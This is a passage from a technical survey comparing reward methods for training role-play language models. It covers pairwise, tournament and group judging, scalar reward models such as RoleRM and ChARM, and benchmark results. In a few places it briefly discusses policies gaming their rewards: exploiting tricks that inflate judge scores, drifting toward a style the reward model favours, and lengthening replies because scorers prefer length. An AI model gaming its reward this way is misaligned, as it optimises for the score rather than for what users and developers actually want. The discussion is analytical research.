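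The best seed then plays the worst, so A meets D and B meets C. A and B win, and A wins the final. Replies that reach a later round rank higher, and total scores separate those that go out in the same round, so C finishes above D. The reward is

1 − rank / (G − 1),

where the best reply has rank 0. This gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 again.

Seeding matters because a random draw would put A against B in the first round a third of the time. B would then finish third at best, and its advantage would be −0.45 instead of +0.45.

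A tournament among G replies takes G − 1 comparisons for the seeding and another G − 1 for the knockout. For four replies that makes six, the same as comparing every pair. The tournament saves comparisons only in larger groups, taking 14 instead of 28 for eight replies and 30 instead of 120 for 16. It seems to lose little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' travel-planning models won 32.5% of their test comparisons after tournament training, 32.9% after training on every pair, and 27.8% after training on rankings from the anchor comparisons alone.

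### One reading of the whole group

Comparative Policy Optimization (CPO), from Ye and colleagues, calls the judge only once per group. The prompt contains the character profile, the scene, the conversation and all the replies. The judge writes an analysis of each reply, ranks it and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The judge is instructed to make the scores reflect the relative differences between replies. GRPO's formula then turns the scores into advantages.

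Ye and colleagues subtract a length penalty before that step. Replies of up to 68 tokens have no penalty. For replies of 69 to 128 tokens, the penalty is the number of tokens above 68, divided by 128, so a reply of 100 tokens loses 0.25. Longer replies lose a full point, which reduces their reward to zero.

The lighthouse replies are too short for a penalty. If the judge scores them 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.20, the advantages are +0.98, +0.61, +0.05 and −1.63. Unlike a ranking, these scores can show that D is far behind, so C's probability hardly changes instead of going down. But the judge has to choose the numbers, and it may still give ties or gaps that mean little. Checking for position bias would also require shuffling the replies and asking the judge again, which adds one call each time.

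### What the judging costs

Every call repeats the character profile and the conversation, so the number of calls alone doesn't measure the total compute. The last column of the table assumes that the profile and conversation together take up 2,000 tokens and that each reply has 100.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Calls for eight replies | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks out of five, one reply at a time | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 8 | 16,800 |
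| P3O, averaged over the group | +0.57 | +0.38 | +0.21 | −1.15 | 8 (reward model) | 16,800 |
| Random pairs, both orders (A–B and C–D) | +0.93 | −1.00 | +1.07 | −1.00 | 8 | 17,600 |
| Random reference, one vote (C) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 7 | 15,400 |
| Seeded tournament, both orders | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 28 | 61,600 |
| Every pair, both orders | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 56 | 123,200 |
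| Joint scoring | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.05 | −1.63 | 1 | 2,800 |

Comparison therefore needn't cost more than pointwise scoring. Random pairs need the same number of calls, and joint scoring needs far fewer tokens, at least for reading. (The judge still writes an analysis of every reply, so the saving on output is smaller.)

Comparing every pair in one group of eight replies takes 56 judge calls. The same number of calls could compare random pairs in seven such groups, with each reply used once. Both give 28 verdicts, but the second option covers 56 replies to seven prompts instead of eight replies to one. It is probably the better use of the judge in role-play, where the policy can write extra replies with little compute. When each reply is a long report or requires many searches, it makes more sense to use the calls to rank a few replies accurately.

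### How much of the comparison survives

All of these group methods give each reply one number before the update, so they can't preserve a cycle of preferences. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, so the win rates are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. The advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. Marks of 4, 4, 4 and 3 would give the same advantages, even though the judge had a definite preference within each pair of A, B and C.

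Random pairs give the same result on average, but any single update lowers one of the three good replies. The tournament produces a strict order that isn't in the verdicts. If A is the top seed, it beats D and then wins the final, because B has eliminated C, the only reply that could have beaten A. B or C would win in the same way as top seed, so a small difference in the seeding scores decides which of three equally successful replies gets +1.34 and which gets −0.45. With joint scoring, the judge has to resolve the cycle when it assigns the scores.

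Using the pairs directly in the update would not help much, because the contributions from all the pairs still add up to a single number for each reply. Suppose a developer replaced the score difference in P3O with the judge's verdict, raising the winner and lowering the loser of every pair by the same amount. A, B and C would each have two wins and one loss, for a total of +1, and D would have three losses, for −3. These totals are in the same proportion as the advantages from win rates.

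A cycle can still affect training over many updates, because a reply's win rate depends on the other replies in its group. If the policy favours A, most groups will contain several replies like A, and a reply like C will beat them and get a high reward. The policy may then move towards C, later towards B, and then back to A. A fixed score for each reply would not cause this circling. The process resembles the game in Nash learning, but simple updates may keep circling without settling on an even mixture.

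In practice, comparison therefore gives a finer and less noisy ranking of the responses within each group. Some of this benefit may be possible without a judge that compares responses. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that in groups of two, GRPO's advantages depend only on which response has the higher reward. Pointwise scores then have the same effect as a pairwise comparison.

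In larger groups, developers can convert scores into win rates by calculating the share of other replies that each one outscores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tried this as a control in image generation. Training directly on pointwise scores made the images drift towards a dark style that the reward model scored highly. Training on win rates computed from the same model's scores greatly reduced the drift, even though the reward model still scored each image separately.

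A likely reason is that ranks limit the influence of extreme scores. In a group of 16, a reply that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to 3.87 under GRPO, but the top rank gives an advantage of only 1.63. If the policy finds a trick that earns an inflated score, ranking weakens the reward for it. But ranking can't restore an order that the scores don't contain, so a judge that compares replies directly is still better when separate scores are tied or mostly noise. To measure how much better, researchers would need to train one model on the judge's comparisons and another on win rates computed from the same judge's separate scores.

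## Can a scalar reward model trained on comparisons judge role-play?

A reward model that gives each reply a single score can judge role-play fairly well if it is trained on enough comparisons of role-play replies. General-purpose reward models do much worse, and some do no better than chance. Both kinds give a single score, so the poor results of general-purpose models aren't good evidence that role-play needs a judge that compares replies.

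Most of the evidence comes from Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*. They built a test for role-play scorers, found that existing ones did poorly on it, and trained a better one.

### The RoleRMBench test

Each question in RoleRMBench consists of a character profile, a conversation, and two versions of the character's last reply. A reward model scores both replies and is right if it gives the higher score to the one annotators preferred. The questions cover seven capabilities: storytelling, scene changes, staying in character, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness, which means holding the user's interest through expressive language.

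The dialogues come from four role-play datasets. Some already had preference pairs. For the others, the preferred replies came from novels, films and television scripts, and the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote alternatives. The model also rephrased the human-written replies so that their style wouldn't reveal which ones they were. Annotators' disagreement rate fell from 14.2% to 2.8% after the rephrasing.

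Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing judged every pair. They kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Of one initial pool of 1,000 pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter, and the annotators kept only 172.

RoleRMBench leaves out the hard trade-offs, such as a wittier reply that strays from the character. It also has only one pair for each dialogue, so it can't contain a cycle of preferences. A scalar model could therefore, in principle, answer every question correctly. The benchmark measures how well a model has learned people's preferences, not whether scalar scores can represent all of them.

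| Scorer | Kind | Average | Staying in character | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | Reward model for role-play | 88.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | General reward model | 70.6% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | General reward model | 70.1% | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted judge | 69.3% | 59.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 69.1% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
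| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 67.6% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 65.2% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| CharacterRM | Reward model for role-play | 61.1% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | General reward model | 52.0% | 45.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | General reward model | 47.2% | 39.4% | 45.6% |

The published percentages imply that the test has 50 to 71 pairs for each capability and 431 in all. Averages near 70% therefore have a standard error of about two points, so the order of the leading general models is weak evidence of which is better. Four of the 16 general reward models scored between 47% and 54%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

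Ding and colleagues tested each prompted judge in two ways, by having it compare the replies in both orders and by having it score them separately from 0 to 9, and reported the better result. Comparing the replies therefore did not take any of these judges past 70% either. (The judges date from 2025, and current models may do better.)

GPT-4o scored 69% here, but in earlier work cited by Ding and colleagues, its ratings of whole role-play conversations were 85–90% similar to people's. The two measures are different, but the gap resembles Landesberg's finding that a judge's scores can track overall quality even when the judge is poor at ranking responses to the same prompt, which is the ability needed for training.

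### What RoleRM learned from

RoleRM is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that outputs one score per reply. Ding and colleagues trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. It differs from the general reward models mainly in its training data.

Trained annotators read the character profile and dialogue for about 35,000 conversations, then ranked five candidate replies to each, picking the best and worst before ordering the rest. Ding and colleagues call the result "continuous implicit preferences", but neither the rankings nor the loss records how much better one reply is than another. They added 50,000 dialogues from existing role-play datasets and about 106,000 general preference pairs to these data.

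The resulting 88.3% is 17.7 percentage points above the best general reward model, a relative improvement that the paper gives as "over 24%". Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.5%, while its successor, which uses the same base model but a much larger collection of preferences, scored 64.2%. Neither gain required a change from scalar to pairwise output.

Ding and colleagues also argue that rankings suit role-play better than ratings, because ratings are noisy and differ between annotators. This is plausible given the experiments on paintings, but Ding and colleagues did not test it by training a second model on ratings from the same annotators. More generally, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that there was little evidence on whether Bradley-Terry training or regression on ratings works better, because researchers lacked matching data in both formats.

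### Which pairs to take from a ranking

A ranking of five replies, A to E, contains ten pairs, and a developer need not use them all. Ding and colleagues tried three selections:

- Neighbouring replies only, such as A over B and B over C. This gives four pairs per ranking and gave about 140,000 in total.
- Every pair that includes the best or the worst reply. This gives up to seven pairs per ranking and gave about 220,000 in total.
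- Every pair, which gave about 290,000 in total.

Training on neighbouring pairs worked worst and did not converge reliably. With best-and-worst pairs, accuracy rose early and then fluctuated. With all pairs, it rose steadily for two passes through the data and dipped slightly in the third. Ding and colleagues plot these results but do not give final accuracies, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of pairs matters.

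In theory, neighbouring pairs should be enough, because the gap between A and E is the sum of the four gaps between neighbours. But annotators are most likely to order neighbours wrongly. If the five replies have true scores half a point apart and people choose between them according to Bradley-Terry, the better reply wins 62% of comparisons between neighbours and 88% of those between A and E. Its average win rate is 75% across the best-and-worst pairs and 72% across all pairs. The neighbouring selection also had the fewest examples, which may account for part of its failure.

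Cleaning the data helped both other selections. Ding and colleagues removed uncertain examples by majority vote and a second check, after which accuracy was higher and more stable. They then had several experts review the uncertain rankings, but asked only for the best and worst replies because even experienced annotators found full rankings difficult. Adding the pairs the experts agreed on improved the model again.

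### How much of the gain comes from familiar data?

RoleRM had several advantages over the general models on RoleRMBench. Its training data drew on the same four role-play datasets as the test. Ding and colleagues kept the training and test examples strictly separate, but the same books and characters may still appear in both. Some of the added training dialogues originally had only a human-written reply, and the team generated preferences for them, much as it did for the test. RoleRM could have learned to recognise traces of human writing that survived the rephrasing.

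The annotators who ranked the training replies were also told to consider the same seven capabilities that define the test. Their guidelines favoured replies that show empathy, advance the plot and keep the conversation going, and penalised wordy ones, typically those over about 80 words. Under these rules, Marta's blunt "You need free time to be lonely" might lose to the warmer but flatter reply C. A model that has learned the guidelines would then be bad at predicting the choices of a reader who enjoys her bluntness.

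RoleRM's score is therefore good evidence that a scalar model can learn one consistent set of role-play preferences from comparisons. The score probably overstates how well the model would do with new characters and different readers. Ding and colleagues give no accuracy for a version trained without the shared datasets, so we don't know how much those datasets helped.

They also did not train a policy with RoleRM. A high benchmark score may not carry over to training. Hu, He and colleagues make this point in *CE-RM* about language models used as reward models. They attribute the problem partly to the dominance of pairwise evaluation and propose a model that scores each response alone.

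Some developers have moved towards pairwise comparison instead. *HER RM 32B*, a model card, describes a role-play reward model that reads two replies and picks the better one. The model was trained on more than 300,000 preference pairs, balanced to avoid position bias. Testing it and RoleRM on the same unfamiliar characters would be informative, though the two models also differ in size and training data.

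### A required gap that varies by example

Another way to improve a scalar reward model is to change the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss treats every pair alike, whether the chosen reply is far better or the annotators could hardly decide. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an "act-adaptive margin", which changes the score gap that the loss demands from one pair to the next:

L = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − M ).

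To set M, Fang and colleagues keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token, so that it can still write text. The margin is

M = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected),

where π is the probability that the reward model itself would write the reply. If it would be more likely to write the chosen reply, M is positive and the loss demands a larger gap. If it would be more likely to write the rejected one, M is negative and the loss demands less, in case the label is wrong.

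Suppose the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one. The plain loss is 0.13, and the gradient that widens the gap has a strength of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 1, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient is 0.27. With M = −1, both are 0.05. A second loss term, with a weight of 0.01, trains the model to keep writing good role-play replies, because the margin would be useless if the model lost that ability.

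Fang and colleagues derive M from how far the model's predictions are from the distributions of good and bad replies. They drop two terms because these don't depend on the model, but the terms differ from pair to pair and would change the margin, so the formula is better understood as a rule of thumb. As written, it also depends on length, because longer replies have lower probabilities.

M measures how natural each reply is according to the reward model, not the strength of preference that Whitfill and Slocum measured. For Marta, a general language model might well rate D, the bland remark about advantages and disadvantages, as more natural than A. The margin would then be negative, and training would push the model less strongly toward the kind of preference that role-play depends on. Training the model to write role-play replies should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

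### From a 13-point gain to about 5%

Fang and colleagues tested the margin with two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one for knowledge of the character and one for attractiveness. Each started from fewer than 5,000 pairs labelled by experts. The team then used a process they call self-evolution, in which the reward model labels more pairs and the confident labels are added to the data. The table shows how often each version agreed with human preferences.

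| Training | Knowledge, familiar characters | Knowledge, new characters | Attractiveness, familiar characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| With the margin | 67.4% | 62.6% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| With the margin and writing practice | 73.8% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| With self-evolution as well | 74.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% | 62.6% |

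The full method scored 13 percentage points higher than plain Bradley-Terry training in each case, averaged over familiar and new characters. The margin accounted for about half or more of the gain, and self-evolution added one or two points.

However, the baseline was very weak, with plain Bradley-Terry training scoring close to chance on new characters. RoleRM used the same basic loss with far more data and reached 88.3% on its own test, so the margin may mainly help when comparisons are scarce. Even the full method scored 10 or 11 points lower on new characters. If RoleRM dropped as much, it would score about 78%, still higher than the general models on RoleRMBench.

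The latest version of the work, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports improvements over Bradley-Terry of 4.85% on role-play and 2.95% on general tasks, much smaller than the original 13 points. The newer figures are better to rely on. The margin doesn't seem to be specific to subjective judgement. In the 2025 experiments on RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 94.8% on reasoning but only from 88.3% to 88.9% on ordinary chat.

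### Policies trained with the adaptive margin

To train policies, Fang and colleagues built RoleplayPref, a dataset of 16,888 dialogues in Chinese and English with 1,108 characters, from comic-book heroes to athletes. GPT-4o wrote an opening scene for each dialogue, and two language models played the user and the character. Six models then wrote replies to the same point in the conversation. Fang and colleagues' own reward model scored these replies, so most of the dataset's preference labels come from that model rather than from people.

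The team used 6,864 of these examples to train Qwen models with DPO. The policies therefore learned from pairs, but scalar scores determined which reply in each pair counted as better. Two benchmarks scored the trained models on a five-point scale. CharacterEval uses its own trained scorer, and RoleplayEval, which Fang and colleagues created, uses GPT-4o as its scorer.

| Policy | CharacterEval | RoleplayEval, Chinese | RoleplayEval, English |
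|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| After DPO, plain Bradley-Terry rewards | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| After DPO, full method | 3.58 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 3.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| After DPO, plain Bradley-Terry rewards | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| After DPO, full method | 3.75 | 4.07 | 4.10 |

The better reward model produced the better policy in every case, which supports the view that a scalar reward can work in role-play if the reward model is good enough. With the plain Bradley-Terry rewards, the smaller policy scored slightly higher on CharacterEval for attractiveness but lower for conversation, and its RoleplayEval scores fell.

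Most of the apparent progress is on CharacterEval, where the full method raised the smaller policy's score by 0.33, compared with 0.04 and 0.08 on RoleplayEval. In a separate evaluation of 200 replies, five annotators preferred the larger policy to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a commercial role-play model. But they did not compare it with the policy trained on plain Bradley-Terry rewards, so the evidence that the margin helps comes from automatic scorers. The 2026 version replaces DPO with methods such as GRPO and again reports leading results on CharacterEval.

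### The scorer behind CharacterEval

These results are only as reliable as the CharacterEval scorer, which appears to be the same CharacterRM that got 61.1% on RoleRMBench. The *RoleRMBench Leaderboard* links its CharacterRM entry to BaichuanCharRM, the model Ye and colleagues say they used to score CharacterEval.

CharacterEval reports conversational ability, character consistency and attractiveness. In the two RoleRMBench categories closest to these, CharacterRM judged 40 of 71 pairs correctly on staying in character and 38 of 68 on attractiveness. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. CharacterRM did better on coherence over many turns, where it judged 41 of 63 pairs correctly.

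The test may be somewhat unfair to CharacterRM, which is the scorer for CharacterEval. CharacterEval is a Chinese benchmark, while RoleRMBench also draws on English dialogues. CharacterEval also uses CharacterRM to score 12 separate qualities, such as fluency and empathy, whereas RoleRMBench requires a single judgment of each reply.

A weak scorer can rank policies correctly if its errors are random, because a benchmark averages over thousands of replies. Suppose policy X writes the better reply to 60% of prompts and policy Y to the other 40%. A scorer that is right 61% of the time will favour X on 52% of prompts. Over CharacterEval's 4,564 samples, that is enough to identify X as better, although the lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to about four. But if the scorer also favours longer replies, and this shifts 5% of its verdicts to Y, Y will come out ahead, and a larger sample will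 only make this wrong result look more certain.

Such errors matter most when researchers compare training methods, because different rewards can change the length and style of replies as well as their quality. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) still reports CharacterEval results from the benchmark's own reward model. A lead on CharacterEval deserves more trust when people also notice the improvement. To check this for their comparative method, Ye and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 50 simulated conversations for every pair of models.

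## What happened when role-play models were trained on comparative rewards?

Two studies have tested comparative rewards in role-play directly, by training one model on comparisons and a matching model on separate scores. Ye and colleagues tested CPO, in which the judge reads the whole group of responses and scores them all at once. Cao and colleagues tested PPR-GDE, which compares random pairs of responses and adds a bonus for variety. Both report that the model trained on comparisons did better, but most of the differences are small, and the clearest ones come from LLM judges rather than people.

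### CPO on three models

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA-3-8B on role-play dialogues and fiction, then trained each model further with either GRPO or CPO. In this second phase, the model wrote 16 replies at each point in a conversation with a simulated user, played by another role-play model, Doubao-Pro-Character. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each reply alone for GRPO and all 16 together for CPO. The other settings were the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of showing the judge all the replies together.

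Two benchmarks then scored single replies. CharacterEval used the scorer described in the previous section, and CharacterBench used its own trained scorer, which covers memory, knowledge, personality, emotion, morality and believability.

| Model | CharacterEval, before RL | GRPO | CPO | CharacterBench, before RL | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
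| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

CPO beat GRPO in all six comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.08 points. On CharacterEval, only the 7B model scored higher than it had before reinforcement learning. CPO led on LLaMA-3-8B because GRPO made that model slightly worse, while CPO left its score unchanged. The CharacterEval scorer is weak, so the consistent direction of these results is more informative than their size.

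The judge's instructions gave priority to replies that would appeal to the user through plot twists, suspense and vivid detail. Somewhat surprisingly, the 7B model's engagement score on CharacterBench was no higher with CPO than with GRPO (3.11 against 3.12). Its gains were mainly in remembering the conversation (3.44 against 3.29) and behaving in character (3.38 against 3.14). CPO led to lower human-likeness scores than GRPO on both Qwen models but a higher score on LLaMA.

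### Whole conversations in CharacterArena

CharacterEval and CharacterBench test a model on one reply to a conversation it did not write. A model can do well on such a test and still lose track of the conversation after ten of its own replies. Ye and colleagues therefore built CharacterArena, in which two models play the same character in the same scene, each in a separate 15-turn conversation with the same simulated user. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, compares the two conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. The team ran 50 scenes for each pair of models.

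| Model | GRPO against the starting model | CPO against the starting model | CPO against GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 54% | 68% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68% | 66% | 68% |

CPO won about 65% of its comparisons with GRPO across the three models. If the methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times. This is the study's best evidence that training with CPO produces responses an LLM judge prefers.

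In the other two columns, GRPO and CPO did about equally well against the starting model, winning 66% and 65% of their contests on average. The 14B results are the least consistent. GRPO beat the starting model 66% of the time and CPO beat GRPO 68% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model CPO should have beaten the starting model about 80% of the time, but it won only 54%. With 50 scenes per pair, chance alone would produce a mismatch this large roughly one time in 70, though it is less surprising given that this is the worst of three cases. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts may have a cyclic component, for instance because they depend on different qualities for different pairs of models.

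A developer with the 14B model who only wanted to improve on the current version would have had no reason to prefer CPO on these numbers. (The gap between 66% and 54% is itself within the range of chance.)

Two features of the test limit how far the results apply. The 294 characters in CharacterArena are the same ones used in reinforcement learning, which is fair to both methods but doesn't show how well either works for unfamiliar characters. The simulated user was also instructed to be fairly passive and add nothing new, which favours models that push the story forward. A talkative user with ideas of their own might prefer a model that follows their lead.

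Ye and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's judgments with those of five human annotators on 200 pairs of conversations. It matched the majority on 73.9% of pairs when all five people agreed, 61.3% when four agreed and 43.5% when only three did. These percentages are consistent with groups of 92, 80 and 23 pairs, which would put its overall accuracy at about 65%. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that supplied the training rewards, matched 64.1% of the unanimous verdicts.

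### Human preferences between CPO and GRPO

The human evaluation covered only the 7B model. Three graduate students read pairs of 15-turn conversations from 50 scenes and chose a winner or a tie for each pair. The conversations appeared in no fixed order, to avoid favouring one model.

CPO won 25 of its 46 valid contests with GRPO (54.35%), lost 18 (39.13%) and tied 3 (6.52%). Ye and colleagues dropped another four scenes on which the three students all gave different answers. If people had no preference between the two methods, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 18 would occur about a third of the time. Against the starting model, CPO had 29 wins, 18 losses and 3 ties, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

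Ye and colleagues describe the human results as more conservative than those from CharacterArena. This holds against the starting model, where CPO won 62% of the decided scenes when people judged and 75% when DeepSeek-R1 did. Against GRPO, the more important comparison, CPO won 58% with both, but there were too few human judgments to establish that people prefer CPO. If the true rate were 58%, a study would need about 300 decided scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

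Fleiss' kappa for the students' agreement was 0.473, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ye and colleagues suggest that this level of agreement partly explains the narrower margins. It probably does, since readers who want different things from a character will split their votes even when one model is better on average for each kind of reader.

### Group scoring outside CPO

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether LLM judges score better when they see the replies together. People and three LLM judges scored five replies to each of 50 conversations. The table shows the correlation between each LLM judge's scores and the human scores.

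| Judge | Each reply alone | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The paper reports these gains as 25%, 15% and 21%, but they are differences between correlations, so the relative increases are larger. Qwen2.5-72B, the training judge, gained the least. Its separate scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in human scores and its group scores for about 34%. These correlations support the central idea of CPO more directly than the benchmark results do, because they measure the reward signal before training adds other sources of noise. However, people who score five replies to the same message probably compare them as they go, so part of the improvement may come from the judge and humans both using a relative scale, though GRPO-style training needs only a relative scale.

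If group scoring gives a better signal, it should help other training methods too. Ye and colleagues tried it with rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and DPO. RFT trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring of its 16 replies, while DPO trains it on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a pair.

| Model and method | CharacterEval, separate scores | CharacterEval, group scores | CharacterBench, separate scores | CharacterBench, group scores |
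|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RFT | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 3.29 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, RFT | 3.08 | 3.06 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, DPO | 3.44 | 3.49 | 3.54 | 3.54 |

Group scores did better in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and the same in one. The gain of 0.18 for DPO on Qwen was the largest in the study. RFT on LLaMA did slightly worse with group scores on both benchmarks.

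The choice of training method often mattered more than the choice of score. On LLaMA, DPO with separate scores reached 3.44 on CharacterEval, compared with 3.20 for CPO. Ye and colleagues suspect that reply length explains the gap, because the DPO models' replies grew to the 128-token limit and automatic scorers tend to favour longer replies. Under reinforcement learning without the length penalty, average reply length also reached the limit within a few steps.

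### PPR-GDE on three small models

Cao and colleagues used much smaller policies, with 3 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. They trained each on 11,895 prompts, with eight replies per prompt, for 400 steps. Some prompts came from RoleBench, a role-play dataset. The rest were common-sense questions that the team assigned to a character, such as asking the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai what makes people feel warm and comforted.

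An LLM judge gave each reply a whole-number score from 0 to 5 for PPO and GRPO, and picked the better of two replies for PPR-GDE. Cao and colleagues publish the judge's prompts but do not name the model, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

An LLM judge scored the trained models' single replies from 0 to 5 on three qualities. Style is how well the reply fits the character's way of speaking. Role knowledge is how much it draws on what the character would know. General quality is whether the substance of the answer is reasonable, ignoring style. The multi-turn score averages three of CharacterEval's measures. The last column shows how many clusters the replies to one prompt form when grouped by meaning, so a higher number means more variety.

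| Model | Training | Style | General quality | Role knowledge | Average of the three | Multi-turn | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 3.78 | 2.65 | 3.28 |
| | PPO | 4.71 | 2.74 | 4.72 | 4.06 | 2.84 | 1.54 |
| | GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 4.06 | 2.85 | 1.98 |
| | PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 4.17 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 3.21 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 2.44 | 4.08 |
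| | PPO | 4.77 | 2.16 | 4.63 | 3.85 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| | GRPO | 4.81 | 2.44 | 4.66 | 3.97 | 2.70 | 2.39 |
| | PPR-GDE | 4.94 | 2.82 | 4.86 | 4.21 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 3.38 | 1.79 | 3.35 | 2.84 | 2.51 | 3.53 |
| | PPO | 4.83 | 2.62 | 4.79 | 4.08 | 2.66 | 1.60 |
| | GRPO | 4.80 | 2.99 | 4.66 | 4.15 | 2.65 | 1.39 |
| | PPR-GDE | 4.97 | 2.25 | 4.94 | 4.05 | 2.83 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE scored highest for style, role knowledge and multi-turn consistency on all three models. On the smallest model, however, its average for single replies was lower than PPO's and GRPO's because it scored 2.25 for general quality, against GRPO's 2.99.

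All three methods lowered general quality on the two Qwen2.5 models while raising style scores close to the maximum. These models seem to have become better at sounding like the character but worse at answering the question. The training judge's criteria were mostly about character and tone, so comparing replies under those criteria was unlikely to prevent this.

The scalar baseline was also easy to beat. It allowed only six marks, and most of the policy's replies deserve a 4 or a 5, so many of the eight replies will tie. A finer scale, or the mean of the judge's possible scores, might have closed some of the gap without comparing replies. The CPO experiment was fairer in this respect because its scores were decimals.

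### The effect of pairwise rewards alone

Cao and colleagues tried to measure what each part of PPR-GDE contributed by removing one part at a time from the 3B model's training. The table also includes ordinary GRPO for comparison.

| Training | Style | General quality | Role knowledge | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.27 |
| Separate scores with variety bonus | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 7.67 |
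| Pairwise rewards without variety bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 1.84 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 1.98 |

Combining separate scores with the variety bonus damaged the model in the second row, lowering style from 4.99 to 4.22. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of pairwise rewards and conclude that these are critical, but ordinary GRPO also lacks them and reached 4.88. The damaged model's replies fell into 7.67 clusters on average, more than twice as many as the untrained model's, so training evidently rewarded variety more than quality.

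The lighthouse replies show how this can happen. Suppose the judge gives all four a 4, and their scores for unusualness are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D, the detached remark about advantages and disadvantages. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group. With the bonus, the advantages are −0.60, +0.20, −1.13 and +1.53, so the update strongly reinforces D, the worst reply, because it is the most unusual. Reducing the weight of the bonus would not help in a tied group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the advantages to the same size.

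Pairwise rewards protect against this. If A beats C and B beats D, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and the full bonus added, D's advantage is −0.43. A tied pair doesn't contribute to the update. The second row therefore shows that a variety bonus is safer with pairwise rewards than with coarse marks, but not how much pairwise rewards improve role-play in general.

The fairer test of that compares pairwise rewards alone with GRPO, in the last two rows of the table. With pairwise rewards, style rises by 0.09, role knowledge by 0.11 and general quality by 0.30, while the number of clusters falls slightly. The first two gains are hard to interpret because both scores are so close to 5. If no reply lost more than one mark for style, replies lost a mark on 12% of questions with GRPO and 3% with pairwise rewards. That could be a real reduction in lapses, or the policy may have found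 a manner that the judge nearly always rewards.

The largest gain is in whether the answer makes sense, the least subjective quality. Pairwise rewards may have given the 3B model a clearer signal about substance as well as style, but PPO with separate scores scored 2.74 on this measure, below the untrained model's 3.11. The variant without the bonus also has a higher average over the three qualities than the full method, 4.23 against 4.17.

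The two methods also treated length differently. The pairwise variant presumably still reduced the reward when the winning reply was longer, as PPR-GDE does, while the GRPO judge was only instructed to prefer concise replies.

### Loss of variety and longer replies

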